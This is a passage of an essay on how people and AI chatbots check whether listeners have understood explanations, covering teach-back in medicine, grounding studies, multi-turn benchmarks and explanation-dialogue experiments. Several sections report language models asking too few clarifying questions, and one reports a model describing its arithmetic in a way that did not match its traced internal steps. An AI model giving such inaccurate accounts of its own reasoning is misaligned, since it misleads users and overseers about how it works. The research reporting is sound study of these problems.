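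The university's own account, by Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, adds that speakers who thought the listener had understood were wrong 46% of the time. This doesn't fit the other published figures. They do fit together if speakers missed 46% of the misunderstandings and wrongly doubted 12% of their successes. Out of 100 sentences, that gives:

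| | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker thought the listener understood | 54 | 18 |
| Speaker thought the listener misunderstood | 7 | 21 |

On this reading, the speakers' judgement was somewhat informative. When they thought the listener had understood, they were right 75% of the time, while listeners understood 61% of all sentences. But the speakers missed nearly half of the misunderstandings, even though they knew every sentence was ambiguous.

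Keysar and Henly then played the recordings to 37 overhearers who knew the intended meanings. On average, they thought listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. Their average was closer to that rate than the speakers' was, though that alone doesn't prove they judged individual sentences better. It suggests that knowing the intended meaning isn't enough to make someone overrate how clear a sentence is. Keysar's explanation is that speaking takes up attention, and that speakers give too much weight to the pauses and stresses they use to make themselves clear. If so, a colleague listening to Priya might have a more realistic idea of how she was doing than Priya herself.

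### Checking in medicine

Patients may remember or understand as little as half of what a doctor tells them, so doctors have good reason to check. Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits between 38 doctors at a public hospital in San Francisco and 74 patients with diabetes who had difficulty understanding health information. In *Closing the loop* (2003), they report that doctors checked whether the patient had taken in anything new in 12 of 61 visits, and checked 15 of the 124 new points they raised. A check could be a teach-back or another request for the patient to respond to the new information. Visits with checks didn't have to be longer, according to *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), a summary from UCSF, the lead researcher's university.

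Patients whose doctors checked their understanding had about nine times the odds of having blood sugar at or below the group's average (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 74.9). If half of the other patients had reached that level, this would mean that 90% of the checked patients had, but the interval would allow anything from 52% to 99%. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, the estimate rose to 15 and the interval widened. Nobody assigned doctors to check, so those who did may also have given better care in other ways.

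Doctors also overestimate how often they check. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019) compared how often 16 doctors in training thought they used teach-back with recordings of their visits. They thought they used it 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time, according to a later review, *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*. After an hour of training, they used it 53% of the time.

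Politeness also hinders teach-back. A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* feared that it sounds condescending, like "Tell me what I just told you." Hospital staff in *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* sometimes felt insecure when they first tried it because it seemed unnatural.

Randomized trials give better evidence about whether teach-back works. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine such trials with 1,299 participants and rated how trustworthy the evidence was.

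| Outcome | Direction of the results | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the right dose of medicine | Most consistent benefit | Moderate |
| Knowing about the medicine or the safe dose | Some benefits | Low |
| Asthma control, blood sugar | Variable or doubtful | Low |
| Tooth care, diabetes self-care, caregivers' confidence | Variable or doubtful | Very low |

None of the main results had a low risk of bias. In several trials, parents also received picture instructions, a demonstration or a special syringe, so teach-back may not have produced the benefit. One trial came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back. All 85 caregivers learned from visual aids how much toothpaste to use on a young child's brush, and about half also did a teach-back. The amounts didn't differ significantly between the two groups, though a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

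Results for adults are also mixed. Şenol and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues that found no consistent effect on knowledge. Patients became more confident and followed health advice better, but the certainty of the evidence was low to very low. In one of the heart disease trials covered by *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, patients who had done teach-back took their medicines more reliably at six weeks than patients who had learned from visual materials. In another, motivational interviewing, a counselling method, worked better than teach-back.

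### Asking and testing

A check is informative only if people who misunderstood respond differently from people who understood. Suppose a doctor explains a new treatment to 100 patients and 60 of them understand it. The figures below are invented.

| Check | Of the 60 who understood | Of the 40 who didn't | Chance that a patient who passes has understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you understand?" | 57 say yes | 36 say yes | 57 of 93, or 61% |
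| "How will you take it?" | 54 answer correctly | 8 answer correctly | 54 of 62, or 87% |

The doctor learns little from the first question. The second is better, even though six patients who had understood fail it. A wrong answer also shows her what to correct.

In the interviews about sharing medical information, one doctor described a patient with diabetes who was taking the drug glipizide. The doctor told him to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later his blood sugar was still high, and it turned out that he had stopped taking glipizide because he thought metformin replaced it. If the doctor had asked whether he understood, the patient could honestly have said yes. Asking "Which tablets will you take tomorrow?" would probably have exposed the mistake at once.

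The tutoring studies support this distinction, since students' answers were a much better guide to their knowledge than their claims to understand. The medical trials also test whether people end up better off. A doctor who hears a wrong answer still has to explain the point and check again, and the second explanation may be no better than the first. This could be why teach-back hasn't consistently improved patients' knowledge, even though it is a good way to find mistakes.

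People can also restate information correctly but fail to use it. For example, a parent may repeat "five millilitres" and still misread the syringe. In two of the trials that measured dosing, parents were shown how to measure the dose as well as given a teach-back, and in one of these they also had to show that they could measure it themselves. The trials can't separate the effects of these methods, but having someone do the task is a more direct check of enabledness than teach-back.

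### Are people a fair standard for machines?

Human explainers seem like a poor standard for machines if tutors miss more than nine in ten wrong ideas and doctors check understanding of about one new point in eight. A machine that matched them could still leave most misunderstandings uncorrected.

People usually reply that a conversation gives further chances to catch a misunderstanding. A tutor who misses a wrong idea may hear it again in the student's next answer, and the patient's mistake came out at his next appointment. The experiments with ambiguous sentences removed such chances, because listeners couldn't reply. Tutoring also works despite its poor checks. Graesser and colleagues cite studies in which tutored students outperformed those in ordinary classes by 0.4 to 2.3 standard deviations, although most of the tutors had little training. Even with a gain of 0.4, an average student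 would move ahead of about 65% of the class. In their own recordings, Graesser and colleagues found that tutors seldom diagnosed errors accurately. They suggest that students benefit from working through problems and building up answers together with the tutor.

An explainer can therefore help someone without knowing exactly what they believe. But the benefit may not come from repair, since tutored students also get more practice and attention. Jeong and colleagues' tutors discovered very few of their students' wrong ideas, even with a whole session of conversation. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites a study of hospital doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor didn't identify the point that the outgoing doctor considered most important, yet the doctors thought the handovers had gone well.

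Repair can also fix one misunderstanding and leave another. The same paper describes a man named Y. Bassok booking a flight. When the travel agent asked for his first initial and last name, he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He cleared that up and spelled out his surname, "B.A.S.S.O.K." She apparently heard the last two letters as the question "OK?", because she said "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

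According to the paper on that experiment, nobody knows how many misunderstandings repair removes, because research on repair has seldom measured whether people end up understanding correctly. Until someone measures this, a fair comparison would give the human and the machine the same opportunities to follow up, then test what the explainee can do at the end. It would include trained explainers, because an hour's training took one group of doctors from almost never using teach-back to using it in about half of their visits. It would also measure how long misunderstandings last, since the man who stopped taking glipizide had three months of high blood sugar before he got an explanation that worked.

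## Why are the checks weaker in machine-learning systems?

### No way for the reader to answer

Many machine explanations give people no chance to follow up. If Alex takes the negative bar on his chart as advice to take out more loans, no one who could correct him sees his reaction. He is worse off than the overhearers in Schober and Clark's experiment, who at least heard descriptions that another listener had helped to improve.

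Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, argues that most methods for explaining AI produce an explanation without establishing whether the person needs one or how best to express it. SHAP, for example, calculates Alex's bars from his record, other applicants' records and the network's scores, none of which includes anything about what Alex knows. So two applicants with the same record get the same bars, even if one works in lending and the other has never heard of a credit score.

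A company can fix part of this without any conversation by testing the chart on a group of customers. If many of them read the bars as advice, it can add a sentence to prevent that. This deals with common misreadings, but the company still won't know whether Alex has misread the new version. A chat window would let him reply, and adding one is now cheap. But Xuan and colleagues' interviewees had a chatbot and mostly kept their faulty methods, so being able to reply doesn't help people who don't know they have a problem.

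### What typing leaves out

Priya sat across a desk from Alex and could see him frown before he said "Negative?". Kontogiorgos describes a person who loses track of what a robot is trying to do. She doesn't ask for clarification, but she smiles and looks towards the robot, which another person might recognise as confusion. In a typed chat, the program gets only the finished message, without the frown or the deleted false starts. The program's reply often runs to several paragraphs, whereas Priya paused after each sentence. If Alex doesn't follow one sentence, several later ones may already depend on it.

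*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes customer-service programs that compare each typed message with a fixed set of requests and calculate a confidence score for each possible match. If every score is low, the program treats the exchange as a breakdown. This check can detect when the program fails to interpret a customer's message, but not when the customer misunderstands the program.

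Users therefore have to notice and report most problems themselves. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of English conversations. Two, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people using OpenAI's language models. In the third, MultiWOZ, one person played the assistant for another. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand. Corrections and rewordings of earlier requests made up 23% of users' messages to the language models, compared with 7% of messages to human assistants. In WildChat, 10.7% of returning users' sessions began with a retry of a request from the previous half hour.

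Users' corrections and rewordings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message was one of these was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% straight after another one. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe early failures as cascading into later ones, but a difficult or badly worded request would produce the same pattern even if each failure had no effect on the next.

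These figures also cover only the problems that users noticed. A user who asked for JavaScript can see that a program is in Python, but Alex has no similar way to tell that he has misread an explanation. If he thanked the chatbot and left to apply for another loan, the log would show no sign of a problem.

Cameras and microphones could restore some of the missing signals, and a system that talks can let people interrupt. Kontogiorgos lists as an open problem how to recognise in real time that someone needs an explanation. Even a system that could do this would detect only the confusion that people feel and show, so it would miss Alex's misunderstanding, because he feels sure that he is right.

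### Training that favours an answer over a question

A language model could make up for the missing signals by asking questions, but its training may discourage this. Training usually includes a stage called preference training, in which a person or another program compares two replies to the same message, and the model is adjusted to make replies like the preferred one more likely. If the comparison covers only one reply at a time, the rater may have to choose between a question such as "Which country are you in?" and a complete answer, without seeing how much better the model's next reply would have been once the user had answered.

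*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on typed conversations between people. The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations to charity. They called the supporter, the teacher or the person making the appeal the expert. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, the conversation up to one of the expert's messages and had it write that message instead. They then counted three "grounding acts": questions that clarify something already said, follow-up questions that ask for more, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said.

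| Share of the expert's messages (people / GPT-3.5) | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Appeals for donations | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

The researchers calculated that GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than people to produce a grounding act, but the gap varied considerably. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions, which made up under 4% of their messages.

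GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study also looked at what causes the gap. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions during fine-tuning and ten more during preference training. For each version, they measured how well the model agreed with human supporters about where a grounding act belonged, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning made no clear difference. Agreement fell as preference training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts. Those correlations are imprecise because they come from ten snapshots of a single training run. But agreement also fell by about 40% on average in a separate set of models that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

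A likely reason is that raters tend to prefer replies without questions. In the preference data for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

In the emotional support conversations, preference training reduced Mistral's follow-up questions from 20% of messages to 16%, but raised its acknowledgements from 12% to 19% and its clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The model was using these last two more often, but in places where people hadn't used them. Prompting had a similar effect, which suggests that it is easier to make a model ask more questions than to make it ask them at the right moment. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, far above the human supporters' 28%. Agreement on where to ask them improved from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with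 0.36 between two people, while agreement on clarifying questions stayed at about the level of chance.

### Questions in real chats

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues report that, in chat logs from 2025, language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for or offer clarification. The humans in this comparison were the models' own users, who did so in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, but they were handling routine requests such as hotel bookings, which may need little clarification. The figures therefore don't show whether a human assistant would have asked more in the models' place.

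Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models also gave much more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply that covers several possible meanings can make a follow-up question unnecessary, but the reader then has to work out which part applies. The models also readily wrote phrases like "I understand", which the researchers say gives a false sense of understanding.

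The same team built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. In about three quarters of them, the assistant should ask a question before or after answering, and in the rest it should just answer. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 23% on average, slightly below the roughly 25% that a model would score if it never asked anything. They correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question in only 2% of the others.

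RIFTS is a harsh test. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, although a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. The researchers chose the requests with a program that forecasts what users will do next, keeping those for which its forecasts were correct and most confident. The program's forecasts were only modestly better than chance (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using a similar program to decide when a small Llama model should ask for clarification raised the model's score to 54%. Part of that gain may come from using the same kind of program to choose the test requests and to guide the model.

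These counts only cover models up to early 2025, so they don't show how often current models ask. A short instruction changed the behaviour a great deal, which suggests that developers can change it.

### Answering before the request is complete

A model that doesn't ask has to guess what is missing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a user gives the details of a task one message at a time. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours. But 8 snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. Someone solving the problem afresh would have little trouble with the new detail, but the model now has its own wrong answer in the conversation.

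The study used 600 tasks in programming, databases, operating software tools, arithmetic, table captions, and summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one detail per message. Fifteen models, ranging from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average in these conversations than when they received the whole task at once. Splitting up the wording did not cause the drop, because the same fragments in a single message produced scores 95% as high as the original. The models did worse even though they could try several times in the longer conversations, which ended as soon as any reply contained the right answer.

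Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs of the same task. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared each model's better runs with its worse ones. The best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The researchers found that models proposed complete answers too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and kept relying on those answers after new details contradicted them. Longer replies contained more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the rest.

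Newer models have improved, but unevenly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues reported in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* that the average for eight models on 414 of the same tasks fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the details came in several messages. Half of the eight were fairly small open models, so the two below are a better guide to what people now use.

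| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Databases | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |

The database results look suspicious because five of the eight models scored either 42% or 43%, despite very different abilities. Something in the set-up may have made the other tasks nearly impossible. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports that the score of a larger OpenAI model, GPT 5.5, fell only from 80% to 76% on a different set of database tasks when the user held back details until two later messages. On arithmetic, it fell from 99% to 96%. The loss now seems to depend heavily on the task and on how finely the user divides it.

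Models have more trouble when users change their minds than when details are missing. When the user in Tack and colleagues' arithmetic tasks also revised some details and moved between related tasks, six changes in all, GPT 5.5's score fell to 80.5%. The hardest change was a switch to a new task that reused parts of the old one. Conversations about explanations often go this way, as when Alex asks why he got 31, then how long his late payments will count against him, and then whether he should pay off a loan.

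A user's questions can themselves lower a model's score. In one version of the tasks, the user asked two questions about a detail they had already given, such as why the number of bags of onions mattered to the total cost. The questions didn't change the task, but the eight models' average fell by another 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on programming after two questions about the name of a function, though GPT-5.6 Luna lost only one point.

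In another version, the user suggested a change and then took it back. In one problem, a chef has bought 4 bags of onions for $300. The user wonders about 2 bags instead, then tells the model to ignore the idea. The average fell to 47.4%, and about 60% of the new wrong answers contained the rejected suggestion. Junle Chen and colleagues describe this as confusing what someone has mentioned with what is in effect. If the same thing happens in explanations, a third-turn repair could fail, because it works only if the correction replaces the mistake. Alex could ask whether to take out more loans, accept that the chart doesn't answer this, and later get advice that assumes he is taking them out.

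None of these studies used real users, and most of their tasks had a single right answer. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) comes closer to explanation because it uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's answers scored 75 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59 on the first follow-up. Claude Haiku's score fell from 72 to 47 by the second follow-up. The later questions may have been harder, so losing track of the conversation may not explain the whole drop. The lower scores still matter because explainees use follow-up questions to get an explanation repaired.

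Researchers have made more progress on fixing this cause than on the other five. Junle Chen and colleagues trained four open models to answer a long conversation as they would have answered a single message containing only the requirements still in effect. Average accuracy across the different kinds of conversation rose from 40% to 51%. Developers have also put much work into training language models to write code with people over many messages, so the strong results on programming suggest that the weakness is not built into the models.

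### Keeping a record of what someone knows

If Alex came back to Priya a month later, she might remember that he had once read the bars as advice, and check that he no longer did. A language model's network doesn't change during a conversation. It produces each reply from the text it receives, so it has no record of earlier conversations unless the product has saved something from them. Many chatbots now save notes about their users, but they can save a fact that Alex has stated, such as his job, much more easily than a mistake he has never put into words. This weakness partly follows from the others, because a system can't record a misunderstanding that nobody has discovered.

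A model can have the whole conversation available and still lose track of what the user currently wants. In some arithmetic conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user revised one detail, but 89% after the user switched tasks and 82% after two switches. In a separate test on databases, they gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the user's current request with every message. When the user switched tasks, the summary raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it got from a single message. Losing track of the request therefore caused some of the errors, but others remained even with a correct summary.

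That record covered only what the user had said they wanted. An explainee's beliefs are harder to record because the system has to infer them, and its inferences can be as wrong as the user models that Gilbert criticised in the 1980s.

The usual advice for conversations that have gone wrong could weaken the checks further. According to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends having the model summarise the user's requests and starting a new conversation with that summary. This removes the model's early mistakes, but it also discards anything the conversation had established about what the user does and doesn't understand, unless the summary includes it.

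Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory instead of the growing conversation. Accuracy improved significantly, and the trained models did better than ordinary ones even when they had the full conversation to read. The training used arithmetic problems, so the memory had to hold facts about a task. A similar memory could in principle hold notes on a person's understanding, such as "thinks negative bars show which way to change an input". But Alex might not want a lender to keep a record of what he doesn't understand about his debts, and Shaikh and his co-authors warn in both their studies that a system that asks more questions may draw out private information.

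### Clarifications that may be wrong about the system

When Alex asked "Negative?", Priya rephrased something she knew about the chart. A language model asked to clarify an answer writes new text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes how the model produced the first answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's smaller models as it added 36 and 59. The model computed the approximate total and the last digit along separate paths, then combined them. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it generated a description of the standard method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This description did not match the steps they had traced.

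If the person who asked had not followed the part about carrying, the model could have explained it again more simply, with an example. The person might then have understood the explanation perfectly, and even passed a teach-back, and still come away with a clear but false idea of how the model adds. Grounding checks whether the listener has understood the speaker, not whether what the speaker said is true. This weakness can therefore create misunderstandings even when every check succeeds, whereas the others leave existing ones undiscovered.

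Hong and Roth's volunteers may have had a mild form of this problem. GPT-4's accounts of its own reasoning raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. But the study didn't test whether the accounts were false, and a true account that doesn't apply to the next question could have the same effect.

People also give mistaken reasons for what they do, but Priya was explaining a network she could study from outside. A chatbot can do the same, as Xuan and colleagues' did by running explanation methods on the network. That largely fixes the problem for a small network that predicts credit scores. The problem is much harder to fix when the language model is explaining itself, because researchers needed specialised tools to trace how a model added two numbers, and most answers involve far more than that.

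### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a formal framework for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version lists misunderstanding a task among the main risks, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files (OpenAI, 2025). Under the spec, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

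The February 2025 version also had a rule headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the guidelines, which carry less weight than the Spec's other rules. OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Spec, so a finance company could set up a chatbot that never asks Alex anything.

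Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the goals and unstated standards behind them. A reader's goals include why they want an explanation, so this gives the model a reason to fit its answer to the reader.

Stating an assumption is a useful compromise because it gives the user something to correct without adding a turn to the conversation. But these rules are about interpreting the user's request, and they don't check whether the user has understood the model's explanation, which is the explainee problem. A model could state its assumptions, ask what Alex meant and answer exactly the question he had in mind without detecting that he was about to apply for another loan.

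### When people would rather have an answer

Developers also have a reason to minimize questions, because people often find them tiresome. The preference data in which questions were less common among the winning replies are weak evidence of this, because a program produced the ratings. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred a robot to ignore its uncertainty and carry on until they corrected it. Admitting a mistake can also make a system seem less likeable and less intelligent.

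Their own study found that people do accept some kinds of checking. They showed 203 online workers pairs of short conversations with a chatbot and asked which they preferred. In the banking example, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot mistakes this for a request to add a new card. It then does one of eight things, such as carrying on regardless, asking the customer to repeat the request, asking whether its guess is right, listing likely requests, or explaining its mistake by showing which words caused it. People generally favoured the list and the explanations because the chatbot took the initiative and they could see what to do next.

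The participants were judging other people's conversations with the simpler chatbots of 2019, so the results may not carry over to language models. They suggest that people mind being asked for clarification less than having to resolve the misunderstanding themselves. "Did you mean A or B?" is easier to answer than "Please rephrase", and it resembles the specific requests people prefer when they repair conversations with each other.

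Answering directly can also be a way to learn what someone wants. If someone wants a name for a blog, their reactions to five suggestions will show what they like faster than five questions about their taste. This fits Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort.

The value of a clarifying question depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. Suppose that answering the question takes the user 10 seconds, that noticing and correcting a wrong guess takes 2 minutes, and that asking always prevents the wrong guess. Asking then saves time on average only if the model would otherwise guess wrong more than once in 12 times. A model that guesses right 95% of the time should therefore answer without asking, and its users would be right to find the questions annoying.

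That calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake. People usually notice when they have asked for a blog name or a piece of code, and it is in those conversations that they learn to dislike being asked questions. Suppose Alex misreads his chart and spends 20 hours disputing a payment record that wasn't the problem. A 10-second question that would have exposed the misreading is worth asking even if only one customer in 7,000 makes that mistake. Alex might still prefer not to be asked, because someone who is sure he has understood sees no reason for a check.

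## Can a system check and repair understanding?

A system can help someone like Alex by answering his questions without checking whether he understands. It can also follow a general instruction to monitor his understanding, or look for one kind of misreading and correct it. Researchers have tried all three approaches with people, and the evidence so far is strongest for correcting specific misreadings.

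### Answering whatever people ask

Conversation on demand is least restricted when a human expert will answer any question. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested this with 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. The participants saw explanations of neural networks that name what is in a photograph. Half saw a heat map, made by a method called Grad-CAM, laid over the photograph to show which areas had mattered most. The other half saw the important areas outlined by a method called LIME.

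To test understanding, the researchers showed participants five photographs, each with explanations from three networks that had all given the same answer. Participants had only the explanations to help them pick the network that would be most accurate on new photographs. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, the best network had relied on the cat's head and body, while another had relied partly on the background.

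Sixty participants then discussed an explanation in a typed chat with what they believed was a chatbot, though a human expert wrote the replies. The other 60 spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation alone. Everyone then retook the same test.

| Explanation | What participants did | Right choices before | Right choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Talked to the expert | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reread | 37% | 40% |
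| Grad-CAM | Talked to the expert | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reread | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people with LIME explanations started out barely better than chance. People with heat maps did well from the start but rated their own understanding at only about 4 out of 7. They could tell which network focused on the cat without feeling that they knew what a heat map was. Talking to the expert raised both groups' ratings of their own understanding by more than a point.

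The conversations also exposed misreadings that the experts hadn't expected. Several participants thought the heat map showed actual heat and the network recognised animals by their temperature. One asked, "if these are pictures, how do they figure out the heat". Others thought the explanation method was the program that classified the photographs. The experts could correct these mistakes because the participants' questions revealed them. But the experts' job was to answer questions, not to test understanding, so a participant who had the same misreading but asked about something else could have kept it.

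The study doesn't show that a conversation works better than a good text. The people who reread the explanation got no new information, while the others got an expert's answers in conversations that averaged 27 turns. About two-thirds of their 397 questions were about the basics of machine learning, or what explanation methods are and how they work. A short written guide could have answered many of those in advance.

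Two years later, some of the same researchers replaced the expert with a language model in *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They started with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles pictures and text. The model generated practice conversations about explanations, a second program removed the replies it classed as false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They repeated this cycle five times.

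Sixty new participants then took the same kind of test with four explanation methods. Twenty talked to the trained model, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 reread the explanation. Each group made 100 choices before talking or rereading and 100 after. Correct choices rose from 46 to 67 with the trained model, from 46 to 54 with the original one, and from 45 to 47 with rereading. For LIME and Grad-CAM, the trained model raised scores by 16 and 12 points, about as much as the human expert had. This comparison is rough because only five people talked to the trained model about each method.

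Three people also rated 30 replies from each model, and judged about 17% of the trained model's replies and 28% of the original's to be factually wrong. During training, the filter had caught a reply falsely claiming that Grad-CAM has no limitations, which could mislead someone prone to over-interpreting a heat map. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and current models should make fewer mistakes on textbook questions like these. But the people who most need an explanation would struggle to notice the mistakes that remain.

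### Choosing questions from a menu

If conversation helps only because it adds information, a written report with the same information should work just as well. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*. Participants had to learn how a model classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. One group got all the explanations in a single report. The other group picked questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one changed, and got the answers in a chat window.

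Participants first judged ten people's incomes by intuition. They then studied ten cases with explanations and, after each one, predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the original ten people, without any explanations. Most people can guess that managers tend to earn more than cleaners, so without the first test, the researchers might have credited the explanations with knowledge participants already had.

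The groups started level, and the menu group did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from the menu group would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time. But the menu group didn't feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident. Hong and Roth's volunteers, by contrast, became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

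The menu didn't check anyone's understanding either. It may have helped by giving people one piece of information at a time, when they had a use for it. Participants who asked more questions about single attributes tended to score higher (r = 0.51), though diligent people may both ask more and score higher. The best and worst performers both rated the "what happens if this changes" answers as the least useful, although the best performers had used them most. A developer who relied on these ratings might remove questions that had helped.

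Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers by "work-life balance", an attribute they had filled with random values to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Some of these people may have been paying attention but misunderstood. If one format had misled more people than the other, removing them would have distorted the comparison. The two groups ended up almost equal, at 53 and 54 people, which makes a large distortion less likely.

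People can understand a system better and still rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (Gaole He and colleagues, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups over-relied on it. Adding a language model to make the conversation more natural increased this over-reliance. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they have seen how the whole system works because they can ask about anything.

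### Telling a model to check

In all of these studies, the explainee had to decide what to ask. A language model can also ask questions. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling it to do so would help. They analysed results from 277 people who had spent up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B.

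For some participants, the researchers told the model only to act as an explainer. For the others, they also told it to monitor the person's understanding and scaffold its explanations, and defined both terms. Afterwards, participants answered 14 questions testing comprehension and five testing enabledness.

| | Told to explain | Also told to monitor and scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Messages each participant sent | 8.2 | 9.3 |
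| Rating of the model's monitoring and scaffolding (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Felt understanding afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension test | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness test | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The instructions led the model to test people's prior knowledge more often, and led participants to give more feedback and do more of the explaining. Participants' ratings show that they noticed the difference, but they learned no more. The study was large enough to make a big benefit to comprehension unlikely, since the true difference probably lies between about 4 points worse and 3 points better, and a single question was worth 7 points.

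Fichtel and colleagues suggest that some people gained even though the average doesn't show it. With the longer instructions, fewer participants got exactly ten questions right, and more scored above or below ten. Checking could have this effect if it usefully corrected some people but used up others' limited time. However, the standard deviation of scores rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

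The model also responded inconsistently when people said they were lost. The researchers compared its explanations before and after such messages using the Gunning fog index, which rises with longer sentences and words. The index fell by 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. These averages come from only 14 conversations, and the results varied widely. Simpler wording isn't always the right repair. Someone who can't see how to win at Quarto may need a worked example, which could easily take longer sentences.

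Those 14 conversations were only about a tenth of the conversations in which the model had instructions to monitor. A program labelled them and may have missed some signs of confusion, but people probably didn't report confusion often. The model therefore had little to respond to unless its own questions uncovered a problem.

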